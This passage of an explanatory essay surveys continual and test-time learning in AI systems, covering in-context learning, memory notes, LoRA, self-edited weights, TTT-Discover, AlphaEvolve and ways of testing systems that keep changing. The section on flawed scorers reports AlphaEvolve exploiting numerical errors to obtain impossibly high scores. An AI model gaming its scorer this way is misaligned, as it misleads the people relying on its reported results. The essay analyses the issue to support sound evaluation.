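| Prompt | After 1 layer | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 → ? | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 5.99 | 6 |
| 1 → 3, 2 → 6, 3 → ? | 4.5 | 6.75 | 7.88 | 8.99 | 9 |

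The weights contain the step size and the comparison rule. The slope, 2 or 3, exists only in the network's activity while it processes the prompt. In the construction, each example can use information from later ones, whereas in an ordinary language model a position can use only what comes before it.

Researchers still disagree about whether trained transformers work like this. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes experiments by Hill and colleagues with transformers trained to do least-squares regression in context. The transformers failed on prompts from a different distribution than the one used in training, and *The Illusion of Replacement* takes this as a sign that they had memorized rather than learned a real algorithm. The failure is good evidence against exact least squares, which would work on any numbers, but weaker evidence against gradient descent with a fixed step, which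 is a real algorithm that can fail outside the range that training prepared it for. If every number in the first prompt above is ten times larger, the first layer of the construction answers 3,000 instead of 60, and each further layer makes the error worse.

### Is it learning?

A prompt that pairs three English words with their French translations only shows a model which of its existing abilities to use; it doesn't teach the model French. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, made this idea precise by extending PAC theory to a frozen function whose input includes the training examples. If the pretraining text is a mixture of many hidden tasks, as they assume, a model can learn one of those tasks efficiently from a prompt, mostly by identifying which task it is.

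Identification can't be the whole explanation. In the experiments of *In-Context Algebra* (2025), transformers learned to treat symbols as variables and to work with relations they could find only in the context. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) tested what matters when a transformer classifies items from labelled examples. The transformer was right 78.3% of the time. Shuffling the labels reduced its accuracy to 49.6%, which is chance, so it was using the link between items and labels, not just grouping similar items. Removing all information about the order of the examples barely changed accuracy (78.2%). The sums in the worked prompt don't depend on order either.

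The largest test is de Wynter's *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), which gave four language models up to 100 examples of each of nine tasks. In one task the model decides whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 0s, and in another whether one string is the reverse of another. The data used ordinary language as little as possible, so the models had to rely on the examples. De Wynter also mislabelled 5% of the entries to guard against memorization, so a model that really learns a task can score at most about 95%. Each model made 1.89 million predictions in the main tests.

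The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the tasks. The averages are for the most successful prompt on each task.

| Task | Average over models | Best single model | Best conventional learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of 0s | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94 | 96 | 87 |
| Recognize a reversed string | 61 | 77 | 72 |
| Check a series of stack operations | 73 | 92 | 72 |
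| Check a vending machine's balance | 81 | 94 | 84 |
| Calculate that balance | 16 | 20 | not tested |

The conventional learners were decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and small neural networks. They trained on 2,000 entries, twenty times as many as the longest prompt contained, so the comparison favours them.

Accuracy was highest with 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful that people usually associate with in-context learning. With that many examples, instructions made of random words worked nearly as well as real ones. But the labels mattered less than one would expect. GPT-4o did at least as well with only negative examples as with a mixture, so it must have got much of its information from something other than the labels, such as the instructions or regularities in the strings.

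De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning but not a robust one, mainly because accuracy fell as the test strings became less like the examples. It fell most steeply with chain-of-thought prompts, which ask the model to write out its reasoning. One reason to discount this conclusion is that he counted answers in the wrong format as wrong answers. When he separated the two kinds of error, the weakness of chain-of-thought prompts became hard to see. Another is that his definition of learning is stricter than he suggests. He requires low error on test data from *any* distribution, while Valiant's guarantee covers only future examples from the same source as the training examples. Conventional learners such as decision trees also got worse on unfamiliar data in all but one of the tasks he tried them on, and people still accept that they learn.

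The four models de Wynter tested date from 2023 and 2024, and he left out reasoning models, which he expected to do better but still be brittle. His accuracies are therefore weak evidence about the best models of 2026. Newer models may still perform unevenly on closely related tasks, because the range of procedures a prompt can trigger depends on pretraining. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, find that pretraining data with many rare, extreme cases help a model pick the right task in unfamiliar conditions but make it generalize less well, especially from few examples.

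In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu and colleagues (2025) find that a language model's learning after training goes beyond memorization of the training text but falls short of an independent symbolic algorithm. That seems the best summary of the evidence so far.

### What is left when the session ends

When a conversation ends, its context does not carry over to the next one. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. Wang described the same reset in ordinary computing. A frozen model with no stored notes adapts within a conversation, but if a user asks the same question in new conversations on Monday and Thursday, the same function receives it in the same state both times.

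Developers work around this with external memory. A program saves notes from a conversation in a file or database, searches them later and copies the relevant ones into the new context. Retrieval-augmented generation, which Meta researchers introduced in 2020, applies the same idea to any collection of documents. A model with such a memory can answer the same question differently a few days later, although its weights haven't changed. By Abel and colleagues' standard, the model has stopped learning if the basis is its possible weight settings, but the model and its notes together may still be learning.

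A note contains only what a person or the model put into words. The note "Double the input" captures everything the model could learn from the two-example prompt. Notes from a week of work on an unfamiliar program might include a good list of bugs, but not the sense of where to look for the next one.

The notes also have to come up at the right time, a problem NARS solves with priorities. *When Memories Get Good* describes a test note about apples that the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up where it didn't belong, while Claude ignored it. This is one user's experience, but the essay makes a reasonable case that better retrieval and longer contexts will make this modest kind of continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

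### Is a good memory enough?

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" for language models, and predicted that nobody would solve it within the next few years. He argued that models are less useful at work because they start over each time, whereas a new employee becomes valuable by absorbing months of corrections. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him some months later. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel still expects that within a decade or two systems will pool what their many copies have learned, so he isn't pessimistic about AI in general.

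Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Others doubt that it matters so much. *Teaching AI to learn* quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks that language models would transform the world even without continual learning. Mowshowitz's point is compatible with Patel's, because a tool can be enormously useful without getting better at a particular job by doing it.

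Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, has a more basic objection, which is that no amount of training beforehand can replace constant updating. He and Javed argue this from the big world hypothesis in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where Sutton also puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen to start a laboratory. The lab aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

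Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, but his experiments with Dohare and colleagues don't establish that. They showed that resetting little-used units keeps a network able to learn new tasks, not that it stops the network from forgetting old ones.

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes a design based on how children and animals learn. System A learns by observing, as a language model does when it predicts text. System B learns by acting and seeing what happens. System M controls which of the two is used, what to attend to and when to explore. Today, human engineers make those choices when they collect data and schedule training.

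According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, System M would stay fixed during an agent's life, while A and B keep changing. An evolutionary process would improve M over millions of simulated lifetimes by favouring agents that learn quickly in varied environments. This is the two-level arrangement of RL² on a much larger scale, except that the inner level changes weights as well as activity. The proposal is a research programme, not yet a working system, and would need a great deal of computing power and simulators that run faster than real time with realistic physics and social behaviour.

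The researcher Andrew Lampinen thinks part of the trouble is that the field concentrated on what turned out to be the wrong problems (*What are the real problems of continual learning?*, 2026).

### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, by Steven Byrnes, makes the most detailed argument against frozen models. Byrnes uses "real" continual learning to mean acquiring new ways of thinking and building further ones on top of them, without an expert to copy, as a game-playing program does over a million games or a person does over twenty years in a career. He points out that no set of notes would let a fifteen-year-old skip those twenty years.

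He then imagines a transformer that watches another network learn the video game Breakout from scratch.

1. The watched network plays for a million rounds, and its own update rule keeps changing its weights.
2. The transformer trains on the record of this, learning to predict the network's next move.
3. Somebody freezes the transformer and lets it play by producing the move it considers most likely.
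4. To go on improving as the watched network would, the transformer would have to reproduce, in its temporary activity alone, the effect of millions of weight updates in a different network.

Byrnes thinks the last step is impossible in practice. He accepts that an ideal imitator, able to consider every possible program, would discover the other network's learning algorithm and run it, and, citing von Oswald and colleagues, that a transformer can imitate a few update steps. But he claims that the only practical way to get the result of millions of steps is to carry them out, which means running the learning algorithm itself rather than imitating it.

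In the worked prompt, each layer performed one step. One reader pointed out that, in general, a transformer's number of layers limits how many gradient steps it can fit into one pass, however long the context. The reader attributed this limit to the transformer's design, so it would apply whatever method had set the weights, and a network with the right kind of recurrent state might escape it even if it had learned by imitation. This seems right, and it makes Byrnes's title too broad, because his argument is about frozen transformers.

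Another reader replied that a model doesn't have to do everything in one pass, because it can write down intermediate results and read them back. If a three-layer version of the worked example gets as far as 5.25 and writes "the slope is about 1.75", the next pass can start from there. In principle, this removes the limit on the number of steps.

Byrnes answers that such a note helps only a model whose weights already contain the idea of a slope. He imagines an experiment, which nobody had tried when he wrote, in which a model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed and then given a linear algebra textbook in its context. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices, and the model would have to work out both from scratch every time it produced a token. Its own notes would be as incomprehensible to it as the textbook. A human student, by contrast, changes as she reads,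 so in week six she can understand a sentence that she couldn't understand in week one.

His opponent doubts that the notes have to stay incomprehensible. Reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, notice when one isn't working and try another. He concedes that current models are bad at this and that it might be very inefficient. Both sides therefore seem to agree that writing can in principle replace weight changes, and to disagree about how efficient that would be. In the Breakout case, if the watched network has a million weights and a model writes each one as a single token, one update takes a million tokens, half of a 2-million-token context window. A million updates take a trillion tokens. A model would need a far shorter way to write down what it has learned, and whether one exists probably depends on the subject.

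Experiments haven't decided the matter. A third reader cited a paper on "general-purpose in-context learning agents", which trained a network to imitate the learning histories of a reinforcement learning agent. He said the network had outperformed the agent. Byrnes objected that the agent had probably kept improving after the part of its history shown in the graph, so the network might only have copied what the agent did later. The reader agreed that he had misread the graph. He still thought that a related system, OmniRL, adapts to tasks unlike those in its training, although it doesn't beat a decent conventional learner.

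To test his view, Byrnes proposed to stop recording the teacher well before it reaches its best performance, train the imitator on that record, and see whether the imitator keeps improving past the teacher's last recorded performance. If it did, that would be strong evidence against his view.

### Changing the weights after release

The obvious alternative is to let the weights change, at the risk of the forgetting described in the previous section. LoRA reduces that risk by adding a small trainable part to a frozen layer:

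output = Wx + BAx

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a width of 8 for the added part, A and B together have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Removing A and B restores the original model exactly. Adding so few weights makes LoRA efficient but also limits how much it can change the model. *Teaching AI to learn* compares it to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which won't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. Doc-to-LoRA, a method that Sakana AI published in February 2026, uses a second network to generate the added weights from a document, with no separate round of training.

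Self-adapting language models, or SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues presented in June 2025, write their own training data and then train on it. Google's Titans design puts a small memory network next to a frozen main model and updates the memory's weights while it reads, whenever something surprising comes up. *Nested Learning* (2025), also from Google, treats training and in-context learning as the same kind of process at different speeds. It defines in-context learning broadly, as a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context, and explains it as a form of associative memory. On this view an ordinary language model has only two speeds, activity that changes with every token and weights that never change after training, and a designer could add parts that change at rates in between. (Some methods update the weights for a single test problem and then discard the update,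 which is a different aim from learning across tasks.)

Synapse, a method reported in November 2026 by researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, updates a trained model with news it hasn't seen. To make sure the news was new to the model, the researchers invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, including one in which Brazil wins the World Cup in 2034. A second language model writes articles, questions, and right and wrong answers about the events, and the first model trains on them. Inc. Russia, a business publication, reports that the updated Llama 3.1 answered 73.67% of questions correctly, compared with 63.32% for one of the best other methods. For Gemma 3, the figures were 79.07% and 53.73%. The updated models were sometimes less accurate than an ordinary database search on exact numbers, such as a hurricane's wind speed. The researchers haven't yet tested Synapse on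 a continuing stream of real news.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes the other result, a preprint by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues in which an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of its own weights. In each session the model received its weights, a set of graded maths answers and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. It could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. In eight sessions under the stricter of two procedures, the model submitted three edits, the best of which raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that damaged them.

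Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The experiment shows that a model can sometimes find a useful change to itself, but a continual learner would have to build each change on the last without damaging what it had already learned.

Companies already sell a more supervised version. UA.News' *Trajectory raises $45M in Series A round* describes a start-up whose clients use feedback they collect on an openly available model to retrain it for their own tasks. Its clients include Harvey and Rogo, which make AI for lawyers and financial analysts. This is closer to retraining on a schedule than to a model that learns from each conversation. Noeri, a laboratory that launched in November 2026 with $110 million, promises a system that improves its instructions, its tools and sometimes its models' weights as it works, with a person approving every change.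 Inc. Russia notes that Noeri has published no independent comparisons. Noeri's founders say that a small system they built beat GPT-5, but only on one research group's specialized tasks.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. On the public evidence up to late November, it hasn't been solved in a sense that Patel or Byrnes would accept. When Noeri introduced itself that month, it said that today's models are frozen once training is done. Noeri has a commercial interest in saying so, and a large laboratory could be running something better in private. Douglas didn't define "satisfying". If good notes and regular retraining count, his prediction looks much better, but both were in use before he made it.

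## Learning in order to solve a single problem

Developers who update a model after release usually want it to do better on future questions. But changing the weights can also be worthwhile for a single question, even if they delete the change as soon as they have the answer. In that case, they want the answer, and the function that the model computes is only a means of getting it.

### A copy trained for one question

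Test-time training copies a model, trains the copy on data made from the question, uses the copy to answer, and then deletes it. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) contrasts this with the usual practice of training a single function f to do as well as possible on average across all the training examples, then answering every question x with f(x). Test-time training instead produces a separate function fₓ for each question x and answers with fₓ(x).

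Suppose the training examples are the squares of the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the learner can only draw straight lines. The line that best fits all the examples is y = 10x − 15, which gives 30 for the square of 4.5. The right answer is 20.25. A line through just the two nearest examples, 4 → 16 and 5 → 25, gives 20.5. That line would be far off at 9.5, but the learner draws a new one for each question. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trace the idea of learning for a single problem to locally weighted regression, a method of this type from the 1970s.

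In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) applied test-time training to language models on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. If a puzzle has three pairs, hiding the answer to each in turn gives three practice puzzles with known answers. The researchers expand these to as many as 250 by flipping and rotating the grids, swapping colours and changing the order. They train a small LoRA component on the practice puzzles, have the model answer the real question, and return to the original weights for the next puzzle.

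On the 400 public validation puzzles, a model with 8 billion weights improved from 18.3% to 47.1%. Part of that gain came from having the model answer several transformed versions of each puzzle and taking a vote among its answers. Combined with another team's model and program-writing system, the method reached about 62%, close to the human average of 60.2%. The combined system scored 47.5% on a hidden set of puzzles.

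A test on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly language-based reasoning tasks, better isolates the effect of updating the weights. A model given ten solved examples in its context was right 50.5% of the time. Training it on those same ten examples as well raised its accuracy to 57.8%. But on Boolean expressions, which require step-by-step calculation, training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 80.4%.

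The ARC scores are now out of date. Akyürek and colleagues' table already lists OpenAI's o3 at 82.8%. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that the model scored 97.5% on the original type of puzzle. The foundation's newest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts systems in unfamiliar interactive environments. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

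### Training on one's own attempts

An ARC puzzle comes with examples to train on, but an open research problem doesn't. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method, TTT-Discover, therefore trains a model on its own attempts at the problem. It needs a program that can score any attempt. One of their problems was to write a faster kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor, and a run on it goes as follows:

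1. An archive holds earlier kernels and their scores. The method picks eight as starting points, favouring those that score well, have already led to something good or have had few tries.
2. The model makes 64 attempts from each starting point, or 512 in all. Each attempt consists of written reasoning followed by code.
3. The scoring program runs each new kernel. A kernel that takes half as long gets twice the score, and one with wrong output gets zero.
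4. The best new kernels go into the archive, at most two from each starting point.
5. The model takes one training step, which changes a LoRA component so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.
6. After 50 rounds, the method returns the best kernel of the whole run.

The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI has released openly. A run makes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500, or two cents per attempt.

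### The best attempt and the average attempt

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to score well on average, because people will use it repeatedly. Someone trying to set a record on a single problem needs only one excellent attempt.

Suppose policy A always scores 6, while policy B scores 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. A has the better average, 6 against 1. But over ten tries, B scores 10 at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65%, so its best score is usually higher than A's. B's advantage grows with more tries. With only six tries, A's best score would be higher more often.

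TTT-Discover's training objective can favour either policy, depending on a number β:

value of a policy = ln(average of e^(β × score))

The exponential gives high scores extra weight. Dividing the value by β turns it back into something like a score.

| β | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 8.8 |

B overtakes A when β is about 0.57, and as β grows further its value approaches 10, its best possible score.

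The objective also changes what the model learns from a batch of attempts. Suppose four attempts score 0, 6, 6 and 10, for an average of 5.5. Ordinary training makes the two 6s slightly more likely because they are above that average. Under the new objective, an attempt becomes more likely only if its value of e^(β × score) is above the batch average of that quantity. With β = 0.5, the 10 is above this average and the 6s are below it, so training makes the 6s less likely even though they are above the average score.

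A fixed β caused trouble because a value that is too large early on lets a few lucky attempts dominate the training, while one that is too small later makes the differences between good attempts hardly count. TTT-Discover therefore sets β separately for each starting point, raising it until the weights are as concentrated as they would be if half the attempts shared all the weight equally. For the batch of four, this rule gives a β of almost exactly 0.5.

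TTT-Discover chooses starting points by the same principle. It rates an old solution by the best result obtained from it, so a kernel that led to 63 failures and one excellent successor still rates as an excellent starting point.

### Changing the programs and keeping the weights

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Google DeepMind system that doesn't need to train its language model. The system keeps a database of programs and shows some of the better ones to the model, which proposes changes to the code. A scoring program then evaluates the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with top scores go back into the database. The model's prompts therefore change as the database changes, even if its weights stay the same throughout.

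Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Calls to a language model are slow, so they usually had the model write a program to search for a good mathematical object rather than produce the object itself. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and could try millions of candidates. Programs that searched widely tended to do well at first and later be replaced by programs that made fine adjustments.

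### A record that keeps falling

One of the 67 problems can be described in terms of probability. Two numbers are drawn independently from the same distribution between −1/4 and 1/4, then added. The problem is to choose the distribution that makes the highest point of the sum's probability density as low as possible.

| Distribution | Height of the peak |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.00000 |
| A formula that was once a candidate for the best possible | 1.57080 |
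| Best human result | 1.50973 |
| AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | 1.50530 |
| AlphaEvolve, November 2025 | 1.50317 |
| ThetaEvolve, 2025 | 1.50314 |
| TTT-Discover, January 2026 | 1.50287 |

Mathematicians have proved that the peak can't go below 1.28, so the record may still fall a long way. NARS ranks its best answers so far by confidence, but here anyone can calculate the height of a peak, so each new record really is a better answer.

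Some of the records build on earlier work. ThetaEvolve, a similar system that also updates its model's weights, started from AlphaEvolve's distribution and refined it. AlphaEvolve reached 1.50317 after Georgiev and colleagues told it about a method from an earlier paper by human researchers. TTT-Discover, by contrast, started from random distributions. The early gains were cheap, since Georgiev and colleagues beat the human record with a few dollars' worth of calls to a small model.

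TTT-Discover's other results varied a lot in size:

| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| Matrix kernel, H100 processor (microseconds) | 1,371 | none reported | 1,161 |
| Matrix kernel, A100 processor (microseconds) | 4,531 | none reported | 2,198 |
| Fishing-net programming contest (points) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
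| Removing noise from cell data (score) | 0.64 | none reported | 0.71 |

The new A100 kernel takes less than half as long as the best human one, but the contest margin is only about 0.01%, and the contest run started from another AI system's program that would already have come fifth. On the minimum overlap problem, 25,600 independent attempts by the untrained model reached 0.380906 and also beat the earlier AI record. On the noise-removal task, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve scored 0.70 with the same model. TTT-Discover set no record on a second autocorrelation problem, where it reached 0.959 against AlphaEvolve's 0.961 (higher is better). It also did not clearly beat the best human on a second kernel.

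*AgentDiscover* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved results early on for roughly a fifth of more than fifty open problems. Other groups have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses an AlphaEvolve-style system to search for grids of 0s and 1s that contain as many 1s as possible without a forbidden pattern.

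### Learning or search?

Georgiev and colleagues call AlphaEvolve "a sophisticated search algorithm", while Yuksekgonul and colleagues call TTT-Discover a form of continual learning. One way to choose between the labels is by whether later attempts depend on earlier ones. A model that makes 25,600 independent attempts and keeps the best is searching without learning, because its last attempt is no better on average than its first. AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover both use earlier results, so their later attempts can be better.

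But this test is easy to pass. A program that looks for a good network of points by adding or removing one link at a time, and keeps each change that helps, also depends on its earlier attempts. Few people would say that it learns, because it makes its last change in the same way as its first. A stricter test is whether the program changes how it makes attempts as well as where it starts. TTT-Discover passes because training changes the model. AlphaEvolve partly passes when the programs in its database are themselves search methods. Its model may also learn something from the programs in its prompt, although according to *LabBook* (2026) each proposal in such systems draws on only a selected view of the earlier work.

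Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured how much each type of change contributes. They ran versions of their method on the H100 kernel with the same number of attempts:

| Does the model train? | Do attempts start from earlier kernels? | Best kernel (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5,352 |
| Yes, for the best score | No | 5,274 |
| No | Yes | 2,061 |
| Yes, for the average score | Yes | 1,986 |
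| Yes, for the best score | Yes | 1,203 |

Starting from earlier kernels brought most of the improvement, and training achieved almost nothing without them. With them, training for the best score cut the time by a further 42%, enough to beat the human record, while training for the average score barely helped. This is one problem, apparently with one run per version, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The larger ones suggest that search accounted for most of the improvement, but that beating the record also took learning.

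Almost nothing TTT-Discover learns on one problem carries over to the next, because it starts each problem with the original weights. Yuksekgonul and colleagues don't report whether a model trained on one problem would do better on another. It might, since they cite a study in which training on a single maths problem improved a model's answers to others. Akyürek and colleagues tested sharing more directly by training one LoRA component on all the puzzles together, instead of a separate one for each. On a sample of 80 ARC puzzles, the model solved seven fewer with the shared component. Sharing helped on BIG-Bench Hard, perhaps because its instructions make the tasks easy to tell apart.

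Georgiev and colleagues also got better results when AlphaEvolve worked on related problems in one run, since a search method that works for one number of points and dimensions is often a good starting point for another. They report that they got better at writing its instructions with practice, so some of what carried over was the users' own skill. *LabBook* describes a more systematic approach, Dream-RSI, which replays finished searches to improve how the system explores next time.

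The solution to a "single problem" can itself be a function that must generalise. A kernel, for example, has to handle any numbers a user gives it, so it is a method for a whole problem class in Wang's sense, whereas the distribution with the low peak answers one instance. TTT-Discover timed kernels only on the H100 during training, but the resulting kernel was also faster than any human entry on three other processors.

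TTT-Discover therefore learns, but only for the length of a run. Someone who reserves "learning" for changes that help with the next problem can reasonably call the whole run a search.

### One algorithm from problem to answer

A defender of the function-fitting account can say that none of this leaves the standard picture, because the whole procedure is a fixed algorithm:

answer = F(problem, scorer, number of attempts, random choices)

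This is correct, and it describes TTT-Discover better than the similar formula described NARS. NARS keeps its memory between questions, whereas TTT-Discover deletes its archive and trained weights after each problem, so two runs on the same problem differ only in their random choices and in small variations in measured running times. Resetting a learner after each problem makes its whole adaptive process a function of the problem. The straight-line example is simpler. The learner draws a different line for each question, but it always gives the same answer for 4.5, and its answers to all possible questions form one fixed curve.

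But the researchers wrote F before the run, so the run doesn't learn it. The run fits a series of policies, each replacing the last, and none of them is the product. F also doesn't explain why attempt 25,000 is likely to be better than attempt 1. To explain that, we have to include the archive and the weights, which are the learner's state during the run.

The reduction also depends on starting each run without earlier results. When ThetaEvolve began with AlphaEvolve's distribution, its answer depended on what another system had done earlier. In another case, Georgiev and colleagues had a bound of 0.8962. After seeing that two mathematicians had reached 0.9016, they let AlphaEvolve run for longer and reached 0.961. If researchers keep feeding old records into new runs, each run is a fixed algorithm, but the answers to the same problem keep improving and depend on everything the researchers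 have tried so far.

### When the scorer is wrong

Georgiev and colleagues' first problem was another question about how a function overlaps with a shifted copy of itself. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and the scoring program estimated areas numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the estimate to get an impossibly high score.

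For example, suppose a scorer estimates the area under a curve by checking the height every 0.1 units, multiplying each height by 0.1, and adding the results. A spike 1,000 units high and 0.0001 wide has an area of 0.1, but if it sits exactly on one of the checked points, the scorer's estimate is 100. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now restrict the search to step functions with fixed steps, as they did for the related problems. A program can calculate the area under a step function exactly by adding up the areas of its steps.

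Such flaws are much more dangerous when the goal is to find the best attempt than when it is to get a good average. If one attempt in 10,000 gets a false high score, the average hardly changes. But a run of 25,600 attempts has a 92% chance of including at least one such attempt, and the method will return it as its best solution. During the run, the method will also use the false solution as a starting point and train the model to produce more like it.

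Even an accurate scorer may measure only part of what people want. The kernel competition's organizers confirmed that TTT-Discover's kernel met the rules, but warned that its lower-precision numbers might cause instability in full-scale use. Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that a higher score for removing noise from cell data doesn't guarantee better biological results, and the outside biologist who reviewed the result asked for further tests.

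Designing a good scorer takes work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but mathematical bounds are unusually easy to check.

The score also has to show partial progress. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues found that a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of touching pairs, because it improves as two cylinders move closer, even before they touch. TTT-Discover currently works only on problems with a continuous score. If attempts are scored only as right or wrong and all 512 are wrong, they all get the same score and the model has nothing to learn from.

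## Testing a system that keeps changing

TTT-Discover ends each run with one answer, which someone can check before using it. But a system that keeps learning in use continues to change after testing ends, so it will give answers from states its testers never examined. A benchmark score describes the system only as it was when tested, so a claim about the learner must also cover its update rule and the experiences it may have.

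### What a thousand passes establish

Suppose an office assistant handles 1,000 independent test requests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^1000. That chance is 0.05 when p is about 0.003, so the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

This bound holds only if the test requests come from the same source as the real ones and the assistant is in the same state for every request. If the assistant saves notes, the testers have to restore its original state after every trial, or a thousand trials will test a thousand different versions of it once each.

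Then the assistant goes into service and saves its first note. The bound lapses, because the new state may fail more often or less often and the old trials can't show which. Something survives if the testers know how much the update changed:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of requests answered differently

If the update changes 2% of the answers, the failure rate could now be as high as 2.3%. Comparing two states is easier than testing one, since nobody has to judge which answer is right. But a language model may word nearly every answer differently after a small update, and testers then have to judge which differences matter.

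### Alternatives to a single test

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retest after every update | The failure rate of each new snapshot | Failures between an update and its test |
| Measure the whole run | How well the learner did on the history it had | How it would do on another history |
| Test the update rule on chosen histories | How often experiences of that kind lead to failure | Longer histories and other kinds |
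| Limit what may change | Properties that hold in every permitted state | Everything the limit leaves free |

Running 1,000 trials on every update is practical for a system that updates weekly, which takes 52,000 trials a year, but not for an assistant that saves a note after every task. Repeated testing also gives faulty updates more chances to pass. An update with a failure rate of 0.3% passes all 1,000 trials about 5% of the time. If a developer keeps producing such updates and releases the first one that passes, the chance of releasing one within fourteen attempts is better than even.

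To test the update rule, testers can treat a whole history of interactions as one trial. They draw 1,000 independent histories of 200 interactions each, run a fresh copy of the learner through each history, and give it one request at the end. If no copy fails, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of combinations of history and request drawn this way lead to a failure. This bound accounts for the learner's updates during those 200 interactions because each trial includes them. But running the histories takes 200,000 interactions, and the test would miss a failure that appears only after 300 interactions in a single history.

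A limit, by contrast, removes something from the learner's control. If separate software blocks every payment above £100 until a person approves it, the assistant can't make such a payment on its own, whatever its notes contain. This guarantee holds regardless of the assistant's experience, as long as the blocking software works and the assistant can't alter it.

### Benchmarks that measure learning

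A score for a whole run mixes how good the system was at the start with how much it learned. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running each system on the same problems with and without the state it has accumulated:

gain = (average reward with state − average reward without it) / (maximum reward − average reward without it)

If a system averages 0.40 without its state and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

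One of the six tasks consists of 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for some products and dollars for others. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused, so remembering what a column means can increase its reward. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

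The table shows some of the results, averaged over the six tasks. "Full context" means keeping the whole conversation, Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Mem0 and ACE are systems that manage a model's memory.

| System and model | Gain (%) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Full context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
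| Full context, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
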